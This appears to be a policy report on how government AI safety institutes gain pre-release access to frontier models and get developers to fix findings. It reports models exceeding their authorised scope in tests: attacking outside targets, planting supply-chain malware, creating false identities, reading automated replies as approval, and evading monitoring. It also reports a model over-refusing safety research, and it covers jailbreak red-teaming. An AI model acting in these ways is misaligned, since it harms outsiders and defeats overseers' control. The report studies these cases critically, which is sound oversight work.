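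- who may know about the test and see the results
- what the institute may publish, and whether the developer can delay it
- how either side can withdraw, and how much notice it must give

Most agreements schedule access relative to the public launch, which may now be too late. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks are emerging earlier, during development. An agreement could instead give the institute access from the day the company starts using the model widely internally. Developers would probably resist this, because the model would still be changing and the institute would learn about products long before competitors did.

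Companies have a fair claim to some confidentiality, since news of a test can reveal a launch date. But secrecy makes it hard for legislators to check whether companies keep their promises. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the kind of early access that Google DeepMind had given it to Gemini 3. Narayan, the AI minister, answered that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models under test, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. But in October he told an audience in London that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so the government evidently can name a model under test when it wants to. A yearly list of the companies that had provided early access, without dates or model names, would answer the MP's question and reveal little.

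An institute should be free to brief its own government immediately, even if publication has to wait. AISI gave its Zero Energy results to the prime minister before he spoke on 30 November and published them the next day, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The developer can reasonably have a fixed number of days to correct errors and request the removal of trade secrets or dangerous detail. If it can also veto the conclusions, readers will assume that the institute publishes only the results companies like.

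If a developer had to give notice and explain in writing why it was withdrawing, the institute would at least know whether the developer was pulling out of one test or ending cooperation altogether.

### From Bletchley to the American agreements

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the UK early or priority access to their models for safety research. At the Bletchley summit that November, a larger group of companies, including Meta and Microsoft, backed a plan for governments to help test new models before and after release. The published statement had no legal force and did not specify which models governments would test, when, or with what kind of access.

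Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the big developers had not let AISI test their models before release. Google DeepMind had allowed some early access, but OpenAI and Meta had released new models without it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Whether these companies broke a promise depends on how one reads a vague statement. Sunak had presented it as a firm commitment, but five months later AISI had gained little access. AISI was also new, and in early 2024 companies could reasonably doubt that it was ready to test a model without delaying a launch.

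Governments then began to put the terms of access in writing. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models together and share access to them, according to the AI Security Institute. On 29 August the US institute signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic that provided for access to major new models before and after release. By the end of the year the two institutes had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The written terms may have helped make these tests possible. A year of hiring and building tests also helped, and both companies had an interest in good relations with Washington.

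In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements with CAISI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says they cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research. A Commerce Department spokesperson said the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under "updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* says every major American developer now takes part, but the five companies do not include Meta, which had joined the Bletchley plan.

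It is hard to judge how good the new terms are. Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech* reports that American officials did not say which models CAISI had tested or what the parties had renegotiated. OpenAI confirmed that it had supplied GPT-5.5 for national security testing before launch, but outsiders can't tell how long CAISI had the model or whether the evaluators saw its reasoning traces.

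### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The White House had meanwhile been considering a broader system, which it issued as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order gave the Treasury, working with the NSA and CISA, 60 days to develop the classified cyber test that determines which models the government may ask to see early.

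The order set the voluntary access period at up to 30 days, after officials and companies had argued over its length. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, while some people in industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group. The final version also added the commerce secretary, whose department houses CAISI, to the list of officials to consult.

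According to MeriTalk, the order rules out compulsory licences or approvals, and developers take part by choice. Even so, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a note from the law firm Skadden, advised developers to consider adding up to 30 days to their release timetables. The government gets access before trusted partners do, so a company that had planned a long trial with those partners might release a month later, while one that could run the government's tests alongside its own final checks might lose almost no time.

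The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised its voluntary AI testing framework, but it did not publish the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret, but hiding the rules on timing, confidentiality and withdrawal is much harder to justify, because legislators need them to judge whether the system works.

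The Trump administration's pre-release review covers only closed models, whose developers don't publish the weights, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). Developers of open models are exempt, even though they can't recall a model that turns out to be dangerous. The US government would have had trouble getting early access to Chinese open models anyway, but the exemption also covers American ones.

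It is unclear how voluntary the arrangement is. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a few government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed (Gold, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). The Commerce Department had just used export controls against Anthropic, so OpenAI knew what might happen if it refused. The government later began approving which partners get early access to other new models, according to a CNBC report cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed.

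### The White House request of September 2026

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* attributes the report to a senior American official and a person familiar with the matter. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official then confirmed it to Bloomberg. This is strong evidence that the White House made the request. How far the companies followed it is less clear, because neither explained its decisions publicly at the time.

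The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. The American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before companies shared the models with partners abroad, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". But AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that month. According to Westminster Brief, a British minister had also told the House of Lords in June that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with early access to Mythos and Fable. The American government may have gone first each time without anyone noticing, or it may have been describing a new policy as an old one.

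Earlier in September, Anthropic had not given AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to certain US organisations. De Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee but wrote that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models. The White House request described in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) concerned three other models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. Anthropic may have held back Mythos 5.1 at the White House's request too, but after the export controls in June it also had legal reasons to be careful about giving foreigners access, and nobody has shown which mattered more.

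The request came from the office of Sean Cairncross, who by then was helping to run CAISI, AISI's American counterpart. Lutnick had invited him and another White House official to co-manage CAISI about six months before October, according to a report by The Information that CNA summarises. An official partly responsible for one testing body was therefore deciding when a foreign one could start work, though this does not prove that anyone wanted to favour the American institute.

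Even a short American review can take up most of AISI's testing time. Suppose a developer finishes a model 45 days before launch. If both governments start testing right away, AISI has 45 days. If AISI must wait for a 30-day American review, it has 15, even though the US has not refused it access. A promise of access "before release" does not prevent this, so an agreement would be a little better if it promised a minimum number of days.

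AISI's access has resumed, at least in part. The *Telegraph* reported the American reversal on 11 October, 17 days after the request became public. The next day Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, but he named only Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. That is a Google model, and the reported request was to OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example did not show that either company had changed course. The Zero Energy results are much better evidence, because OpenAI has said that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. But those results, from December, cover only OpenAI's models, so they don't show whether Anthropic has changed course. AISI plans to run the same test on other companies' models.

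Narayan had lobbied for the reversal, and he credited a summit with King Charles for helping ministers and technology executives reach it, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Asked whether it would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". An institute is in a weak position if its access depends on a minister's lobbying and a summit with the king.

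*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) argues that AISI should depend less on early access. It recommends that AISI support private British testing firms and do more research on subjects such as verification, which would help governments check that others are keeping an agreement. AISI could continue this work if the Americans cut off its access again. But the work would not replace early tests, because ministers would still want to know what the next model can do, and private firms would face the same problem with access unless they had something to offer that AISI lacks.

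### Why a developer agrees or refuses

A simple inequality can show why the same company may cooperate one month and refuse the next. The developer agrees to a test if

expertise gained + expected regulatory cost avoided > delay + expected loss from leaks or bad findings

The regulatory term is the cost of a stricter law multiplied by how much the company thinks cooperation reduces the chance of one. For example, if a law would cost 10 units and the company thinks cooperation lowers its probability from 0.5 to 0.1, the company avoids an expected cost of 4. The other values below are also invented. All the expected loss in the example comes from leaks.

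| Situation | Benefits | Costs | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 3 + 4 = 7 | 5 + 3 = 8 | Refuses |
| Institute halves the leak risk | 3 + 4 = 7 | 5 + 1.5 = 6.5 | Agrees |
| Political pressure adds a cost of 2 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 5 + 1.5 + 2 = 8.5 | Refuses |

The developer initially refuses access, even though it expects to learn something useful and avoid some regulation. Better security at the institute persuades it to agree, but by a margin of only half a unit. A government that dislikes the arrangement can then reverse the decision with modest pressure. To persuade the developer again, the institute would need to improve the developer's payoff by more than 1.5 units, for instance by reducing the cost of delay from 5 to less than 3.5.

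Institutes have some control over most of these terms. They can make their expertise more valuable by hiring people who know things the company does not. NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said CAISI's technical and national security expertise complements the company's own testing. The claim is plausible for subjects such as nuclear weapons, where most of the knowledge is secret. Institutes can also reduce delay by having their tests ready before the model arrives, and reduce the risk of leaks by improving their security or leaving the model on the developer's computers.

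An institute can limit the harm that bad findings cause a developer by telling the developer privately first and allowing time to fix the problem. It should not test less thoroughly to make bad findings less likely.

The regulatory term depends mostly on politicians. If everyone believes that no law is coming, the term falls to zero and the developer in the second row also refuses access, since its benefits are 3 and its costs are 6.5. A company may also hope that its competitors' cooperation will be enough to prevent a law, and leave them to bear the delays and risks. Some governments would respond by making access compulsory.

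Political pressure can make developers more or less willing to share models. In June, the White House made cooperation with the American government more attractive, because a company that refused risked harsher treatment. In September, it gave developers a reason not to share models with AISI. A developer can therefore become more open towards one institute and less open towards another at the same time, without changing its view of either.

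The inequality is a simplification. Some managers may want outside tests because they worry about their own models, and those who bear the delay may not be those who would answer for a disaster. It also treats each test as a separate decision, although a company that refuses one today may find the institute less helpful next year. It is most useful as a checklist for an official preparing to negotiate, to identify which term is stopping the company from granting access.

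### When testing goes wrong

An institute may have access to a model but too little time to test it. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate some recent models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. A test lasting a few days would have missed them and might have given false reassurance.

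A test can take much longer to build than to run. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so AISI could have repeated it seven times in a row within two weeks, and more often in parallel. But designing, building and securing the network had taken five months, so an institute that waits for a model before building a test will miss the release. AISI had prepared in advance and expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer, but OpenAI's models solved it on the first attempt. AISI now has to build a harder test, which may take another five months while developers keep releasing models.

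The tested version may also differ from the one customers get. OpenAI responded to the Zero Energy results by saying that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests. The safeguards may well be stricter, but AISI could not confirm this because it tested the model without safeguards. The released model may also be more capable than the tested one if the developer improves it after the institute has finished.

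An agreement could require the developer to record a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if even one number in the file changes. The institute could then check whether the released weights match the ones it tested. The developer would have to explain any mismatch, which might have an innocent cause, such as a compressed copy that is cheaper to run. The hash would not cover the software that screens requests and replies, so the institute would have to test that software again after release.

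A developer can also stop testing for its own reasons. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations in July 2026, by which time models had broken into outside organisations during tests. Such a halt is sensible if the test environment is unsafe, but outside evaluators then lose access just when a government most wants an independent account of what happened. An agreement could let either side suspend risky tests immediately but require the developer to keep sharing logs and reasoning traces from tests already run.

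Models have also taken actions in AISI's own test environments that nobody had asked for or authorised, including simulated attacks on targets outside the task. These incidents are valuable findings, since evaluators would much rather see such behaviour in a simulated network than in a hospital's real one. But they also make testing riskier for the institute, because an error in isolating the network could let an attack reach real systems. After such an error, a developer would have reason to expect a larger loss from the next test.

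An institute should therefore follow the precautions it recommends to companies. It can keep test networks separate from the internet, have someone with the authority to stop long runs watch them, and agree beforehand with the developer on who will tell the victims if a model gets out. It should also let outsiders check its work, because the evaluators who report on such an incident may also have configured the network.

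## Getting developers to act on test results

After an institute has tested a model, only the developer can change it. In 2024 NIST announced that its institute planned to give OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on "potential safety improvements", leaving the companies to decide which ones to make.

### From a finding to a repair

Suppose a tester at an institute gets a model to explain something its safeguards should block. The institute describes the attack in a private report, and the developer's engineers try to reproduce it. If they succeed and consider the problem serious, they fix the safeguard and the institute attacks the new version. The developer may later describe the episode in its system card.

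| Step | Who controls it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | The institute | It arrives too late to affect the launch |
| Reproduction | The developer | Engineers can't repeat the attack, or rate it as minor |
| Repair | The developer | The repair stops one attack but leaves the weakness behind it |
| Retest | Both, because the institute needs access to the repaired version | The developer releases the model first |
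| System card | The developer | The card leaves the finding out or gives it little prominence |

An institute without binding powers has no control over how its findings are handled once it sends its report, because the developer decides how serious they are. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company rates attacks found by private testing firms. OpenAI asks for a record of each attack so that its engineers can reproduce it. They then check how much prohibited help the attack unlocks and whether the model still works well while under attack. Four firms tested Astra's safeguards, and none found an attack that met these criteria.

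The criteria are reasonable, since an attack is less dangerous if it leaves the model too incoherent to be useful. But OpenAI wrote them and also decides whether each attack meets them. An institute can reduce disputes by agreeing on a severity scale with the developer before testing starts.

A repair can also be too narrow, as when a developer trains a filter to recognise one attack without fixing the weakness that made it possible. The institute will discover this only by trying variations of the attack on the repaired model, which it needs the developer to supply.

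### What OpenAI and Anthropic repaired in 2025

The best-documented repairs appear in two accounts that the companies published on 12 September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the only precise repair time. In July, CAISI's staff attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and operates a computer for its user. They found two flaws that could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems available to the agent and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws harmless, but then developed an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

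The repair was probably quick because the attack depended partly on ordinary software flaws, which engineers can correct without retraining a model. CAISI had early access to the product but used it to learn how the system worked, and attacked the system only after release. Customers were therefore exposed to the flaws until CAISI found them.

AISI's work with OpenAI took longer. From May to August 2025, its testers attacked the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons. They looked for "universal jailbreaks", methods that get past a model's safeguards for many different harmful requests. OpenAI gave them unreleased versions of the safeguards and let them read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. AISI reported weaknesses, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI tested them again. The teams met about once a week.

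AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. In response to some of them, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its rules or retrained its classifiers, the software that screens requests and replies. OpenAI did not publish how long each repair took or how many weaknesses remained, but it reported AISI's opinion that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and triggered so many warnings that OpenAI, which had turned off bans for the testers, would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished.

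Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers tests of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before and after release. The company patched several weaknesses. After one universal jailbreak, it redesigned the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack, which, unlike a patch, also protects against attacks nobody has tried yet. Anthropic was still using another, more recent jailbreak to improve its safeguards when it published the account. It did not report how long the fixes took and mostly did not distinguish CAISI's findings from AISI's.

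The ChatGPT Agent case is good evidence of influence, because OpenAI fixed the flaws immediately after CAISI reported them. Someone else might have found them later, but CAISI at least got them fixed sooner. It is harder to say how much AISI helped strengthen OpenAI's biological safeguards in general, because the company also had more than 5,000 hours of other testing.

The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, about a 40-fold increase. This is useful evidence of improvement because the testers were trying to break the safeguards. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method of producing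 universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Repairs make attacks take more time and resources, but developers have to keep repairing their safeguards.

### AISI's findings about GPT-6 Astra

The 2026 system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable mention AISI, which shows that its findings reached the developers, but the mentions don't establish whether the developers fixed anything.

AISI's best-known findings of 2026 are about what models do unprompted. In July it reported that every model it had tested for cyber skills sometimes cheated by taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to complete its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

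Two weeks later AISI disclosed a more serious incident of its own. While its staff were comparing two simulated networks in an exercise with seven models and 122 runs, some of the agents took action against real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, of which OpenAI attributes two to its model. AISI had let the agents use the internet to download tools without telling them exactly what else they could do there, which it named as a possible cause. The institute had to make repairs too, and in October it described changes to its test security.

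AISI then built a test around incidents of this kind. The model gets a difficult hacking exercise, information that earlier attempts have failed, and what looks like accidental internet access, but other AI models simulate everything it sees. AISI counts how often the model carries out a supply-chain attack by planting malicious code in software that other people rely on, even though that software is not part of the exercise.

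Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra also created false identities to deceive the simulated developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

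OpenAI's system card, published on 3 September, gives a different figure for the behaviour, 60 of 499 runs (12%). AISI was still running follow-up experiments then, so its post of 28 September may include later tests or count the attacks differently. The two figures should not be treated as the same measurement.

The card also reports a change that developers and users could make immediately. When AISI's instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, the rate fell to 2 in 500, or 0.4%. Clearer instructions would therefore prevent most of these attacks, at least in this test, though a company running thousands of agents could not ignore the rest. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did, but it sometimes treated an automated reply as approval.

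The main objection to the test is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation. If it attacked only when it correctly believed that nobody could be hurt, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. AISI accepted this limitation but pointed out that, in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before attacking. A model that makes this mistake could do real damage while believing its actions are harmless.

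OpenAI did not include AISI's attack result in the seven-point safety overview at the start of the card. The overview instead says Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* makes a similar criticism of the launch announcement. Socket has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells software security products, but anyone can check the card.

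OpenAI has evidence for its claim. It planted tempting but off-limits targets in very difficult hacking exercises, and Sol attacked them in 55.4% of runs while Astra never did. In a simulation of about 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Both these results and AISI's can be right, because a model can behave better around targets planted within an exercise than when it thinks it has found a way onto the internet. Outside testers are useful because they may try situations that the developer did not think of.

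The overview does acknowledge that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, and AISI also supplied results on this. AISI estimated that, without writing out its reasoning, Astra could solve half of competition maths problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. A model that can do more work without writing it down gives a monitor less to read. AISI did not have time to finish testing how well monitors would work when Astra acts as an agent.

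When OpenAI released Astra, it introduced a system that checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions, and can pause a conversation. The system addresses the kind of behaviour AISI found, but OpenAI credits its own experience of using Astra internally. The July attack on Hugging Face had also already given OpenAI a strong reason to build it. AISI's findings may have had some effect, but OpenAI would probably have introduced the monitoring without them.

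A tendency to attack outsiders is also harder to repair than a flaw in a filter. The developer may have to retrain the model and then show that it behaves well in situations the training did not cover. For some findings, the right repair isn't obvious. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. They found no confirmed case, but a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research. Anthropic could train the model to refuse less, but would then have to make sure it did not become more willing to help with harmful requests.

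While testing Astra, AISI found a problem that is easier to check. OpenAI gives users summaries of the model's reasoning, and up to 80% of these were missing in long simulated cyber tasks. Outside companies that rely on the summaries to monitor their agents would miss much of the model's reasoning. AISI could repeat this test on the public product and report whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

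### Repairing a safeguard and stopping a release

A repair usually takes engineers' time, while postponing a launch can lose a developer customers and revenue. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 accounts describe many repairs but no launch that either company delayed or cancelled because of an institute. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with AISI's attack results in the system card. It was already selling GPT-6.2 Astra when AISI published the Zero Energy results, although TRT Haber reports that customers must pass an extra security check to get wider access. The US government did delay GPT-5.6, but CAISI was only peripherally involved.

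These cases don't rule out that an institute has delayed a release. A company that needs another week to repair a safeguard may choose a later launch date and tell nobody. The institute would know, because it would have the date it sent its report and the launch date the developer first gave it.

In late September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* attributes the decision to the same kind of behaviour that AISI had found in GPT-6 Astra.

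Without more evidence, AISI should not get credit for OpenAI's decision to stop. OpenAI had known about AISI's finding since at least 3 September, so it may have looked for the behaviour more carefully in the next model. But its own tests would have been reason enough to stop. It was also dealing with real incidents, including one, confirmed by Australia's prime minister, in which an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government statistics portal.

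OpenAI released one model after an outside test and shelved the next, GPT-6.1 Astra, after an internal one. Who ran the test may not explain the difference, because Astra may have behaved worse and the incidents had made another failure more damaging. Developers still do have some advantages over an institute. They can test a model for longer, and their safety staff can speak directly to the executives who set the launch date.

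Those executives also have their own rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a model needs at each level of dangerous capability. OpenAI concluded from its own investigation that Astra had reached the critical level for cybersecurity, which determined what the company had to do before release. A group of OpenAI staff reviewed the safeguards, and the company's leaders then judged the safeguards sufficient.

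An institute could ask to send its findings directly to the people who conduct such a review. Before testing, it could also agree with the developer that a particular result, such as an attack on an outside system, would trigger a new review. The developer could still release the model, but its leaders would have to consider the finding first.

### Developers without an agreement

CAISI needs no agreement to test Chinese models whose weights are public. Its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek found that agents built on the company's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in material they read. When a common jailbreak was used, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

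DeepSeek could use these results to improve its next model, but they are mainly useful to buyers and officials, who can act without waiting for DeepSeek to agree that there is a problem. A bank choosing a model for its customer service can avoid DeepSeek or add its own protections, and a government can keep the model off its computers.

Officials can also use evaluations to estimate how soon open-weight models will match closed ones. In July 2026 AISI estimated that recent open-weight models from Z.ai and DeepSeek performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a closed model gains a dangerous skill, officials should expect a model that anyone can download to have it within about half a year. Safeguards on the closed model are still useful because they give defenders that time to prepare.

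Buyers may have reasons to ignore a warning that a model's safeguards are weak. Axios reported that Hugging Face staff used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack on the company's systems because the safeguards on American models had hindered their work. A safeguard that stops an attacker from studying malicious code can also stop the victim from studying it. Evaluators could help buyers by publishing both how often each model refuses legitimate security work and how often it helps attackers.

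Because CAISI also promotes American AI, foreign readers may suspect it of choosing tests that make Chinese models look bad. Joint work with another government reduces this suspicion. AISI has no duty to promote American companies, although it depends on them for access. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks.

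Repairs are also less effective for open models, because users can keep running the old version. A developer has to build the protection into the weights before publishing them, for instance by removing dangerous material from the training data. AISI tested data removal on protein models, which predict the properties of biological molecules, and found that it worked but that further training might undo it. An open-weight developer that wanted to follow an institute's advice would therefore need it during training.

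Institutes that have an agreement with a developer can also reach people outside it. TRT Haber reports that after the Zero Energy test, the NCSC advised British organisations to disconnect any system that does not need to be online and warned that cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. Defenders can follow this advice whatever OpenAI does with its model.

### Correcting the public record

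Most of what the public knows about fixes comes from the companies that made them. In September 2025, AISI directed readers to OpenAI's and Anthropic's posts to learn what its testers had found, and NIST did the same for CAISI. The posts mostly described problems the companies had solved. The companies had good reasons to withhold details that would help attackers, but also an interest in leaving out slow fixes and weaknesses they had decided not to fix.

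Public accounts that cover only repaired weaknesses can mislead readers. Suppose an institute reports 40 weaknesses in a year, and the developer repairs 24 and publicly describes 10 of those repairs. Readers see ten problems, all solved, although the developer has repaired only 60% of the total. They also can't tell whether the 16 unrepaired weaknesses are trivial or the most serious of the 40.

An institute could correct this by publishing a few figures for each developer once or twice a year:

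- how many weaknesses it reported, at each level of severity
- how many the developer reproduced, and how many it disputed
- how many repairs passed a retest
- how many weaknesses were still open after 90 days
- the median time from report to repair

None of these figures explains how to attack a model. If a developer has only one open weakness, publishing that fact could still encourage attackers to look for it, so the institute might delay publication or combine the figure with other companies' results. Developers may dislike the comparison and become less willing to grant access. The institute should put the rule in every agreement and apply it equally, so that no developer can treat publication as a punishment.

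The 90-day figure comes from software security, where researchers often give a company that long to fix a flaw before they publish it. AISI and the NCSC have explored how far such practices could work for AI safeguards. An institute shouldn't automatically publish a working jailbreak, because the developer may have no complete fix for it. But it could disclose that a serious weakness remains, which would put some pressure on the developer and warn customers.

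AISI published its own account of Astra's attacks 25 days after OpenAI released the model. By then, many customers would have read only the company's overview. A one-page summary from AISI on the day of release would let them compare its findings with the company's. The summary would need to state which version AISI tested, how long it had to test it and which tests it could not finish.

Institutes also have an interest in looking effective, so they may prefer to publicise the weaknesses that developers fixed. AISI's report on its own July incident shows that it will sometimes publish embarrassing information, but outsiders cannot tell what it has left out. A government auditor with the right security clearance could check whether the published figures match the private reports.

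## How institutes figure in developers' positions on regulation

A developer that fixes the weaknesses an institute finds shows that it will act on outside advice, but it may still oppose a law. Since 2024 most of the large American developers have asked their government to keep or fund an institute, and by September 2026 OpenAI was also asking for mandatory rules. Testing may have persuaded these companies that they need oversight, or they may support institutes because voluntary testing is less of a burden than regulation.

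### What each explanation predicts

| What to look at | If testing persuades developers | If developers want a cheap substitute for law |
|---|---|---|
| When support grows | After a test finds something serious | When a law looks likely |
| Reason the company gives | The institute's findings | The burden of other rules |
| What it wants in return | Little or nothing | Relief from other laws |
| Its view of compulsory testing | Accepts some | Wants testing to stay voluntary |
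| What happens when the threat of a law fades | Support continues | Support fades too |

A company's call for a binding law may not be strong evidence of persuasion, because the company may only want to lower its costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that voluntary testing costs a developer 2 units a year, a single federal law would cost 6, and a set of differing state laws would cost 9. Before any state legislates, a company that cares only about cost will praise the institute and oppose regulation. Once several states have passed laws, the same company will campaign for a federal law that replaces them, because this saves it 3 units a year, even though its opinion of oversight hasn't changed.

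A company's acceptance of a rule is better evidence of persuasion when the rule adds to its costs and gives it nothing in return. Even then, something other than an institute may have persuaded the company, such as an accident with one of its own models.

### The letters of 2024

On 21 October 2024 more than 60 organisations, led by ITI and ARI (2024), a technology trade association and an advocacy group, asked the leaders of Congress to write the US institute into law before the end of the year. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, but xAI did not. The signatories wanted Congress to fund research and pre-deployment testing, but did not ask for any power to compel companies. They warned that other countries might write the rules for AI if Congress did not act.

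Groups that campaign for stricter laws, including Encode Justice and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, also signed. Campaigners could see an institute as a first step towards regulation, while companies could see it as a reason not to regulate.

The institute's test results can't explain when this support began, because Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had already backed a similar request to the relevant committees in July, a month before the institute signed its first testing agreements. One argument for the institute that summer was that NIST had no regulatory authority and a long history of working with companies. This fits the idea that companies backed the institute as a less burdensome substitute for regulation. But the companies still signed the October letter three weeks after California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, the most demanding state bill on advanced AI. They may have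 expected another bill.

### The submissions of March 2025

The threat of federal regulation fell sharply when Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. His administration then invited comments on its upcoming AI Action Plan. Developers that wanted an institute only to hold off federal rules would have had little reason to keep supporting one at that point.

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, suggested that the Commerce Department give AI companies a single "front door" to the federal government, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute". Companies could share information and let officials test their models in secure government buildings, on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". In return, they would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts and protection from liability, including exemption from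 state rules on frontier model security such as those in SB 1047. OpenAI complained of 781 AI-related bills in the states that year, although many of these must have had little to do with advanced models.

The proposal is the clearest evidence for the substitute explanation. OpenAI offered to take part in voluntary tests and wanted exemption from binding laws. It may also have believed that federal experts would do the job better than state officials, but it did not cite any institute's findings about its models.

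Google made similar requests but linked them less directly. Its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) calls for federal law to override state laws on frontier models, and for the Commerce Department and NIST to create voluntary evaluations for the main risks. It also proposes "home government" testing, in which a developer would work with its own government on a narrow set of tests and other countries would accept the results instead of running their own.

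This would save developers some duplicated work, but it would also give them a reason to refuse testing by AISI if the US institute, CAISI, had already tested a model. AISI has found weaknesses that CAISI apparently did not, so testing by a second government can be worth the extra work.

Anthropic (2025) gave the institute much stronger support. It asked the administration to preserve the institute within the Commerce Department, build on its agreements with companies and give evaluators access to classified computers. It also wrote that if evidence showed critical national security risks, developers "should be required" to test for them. Its recommendations on testing did not depend on relief from state law.

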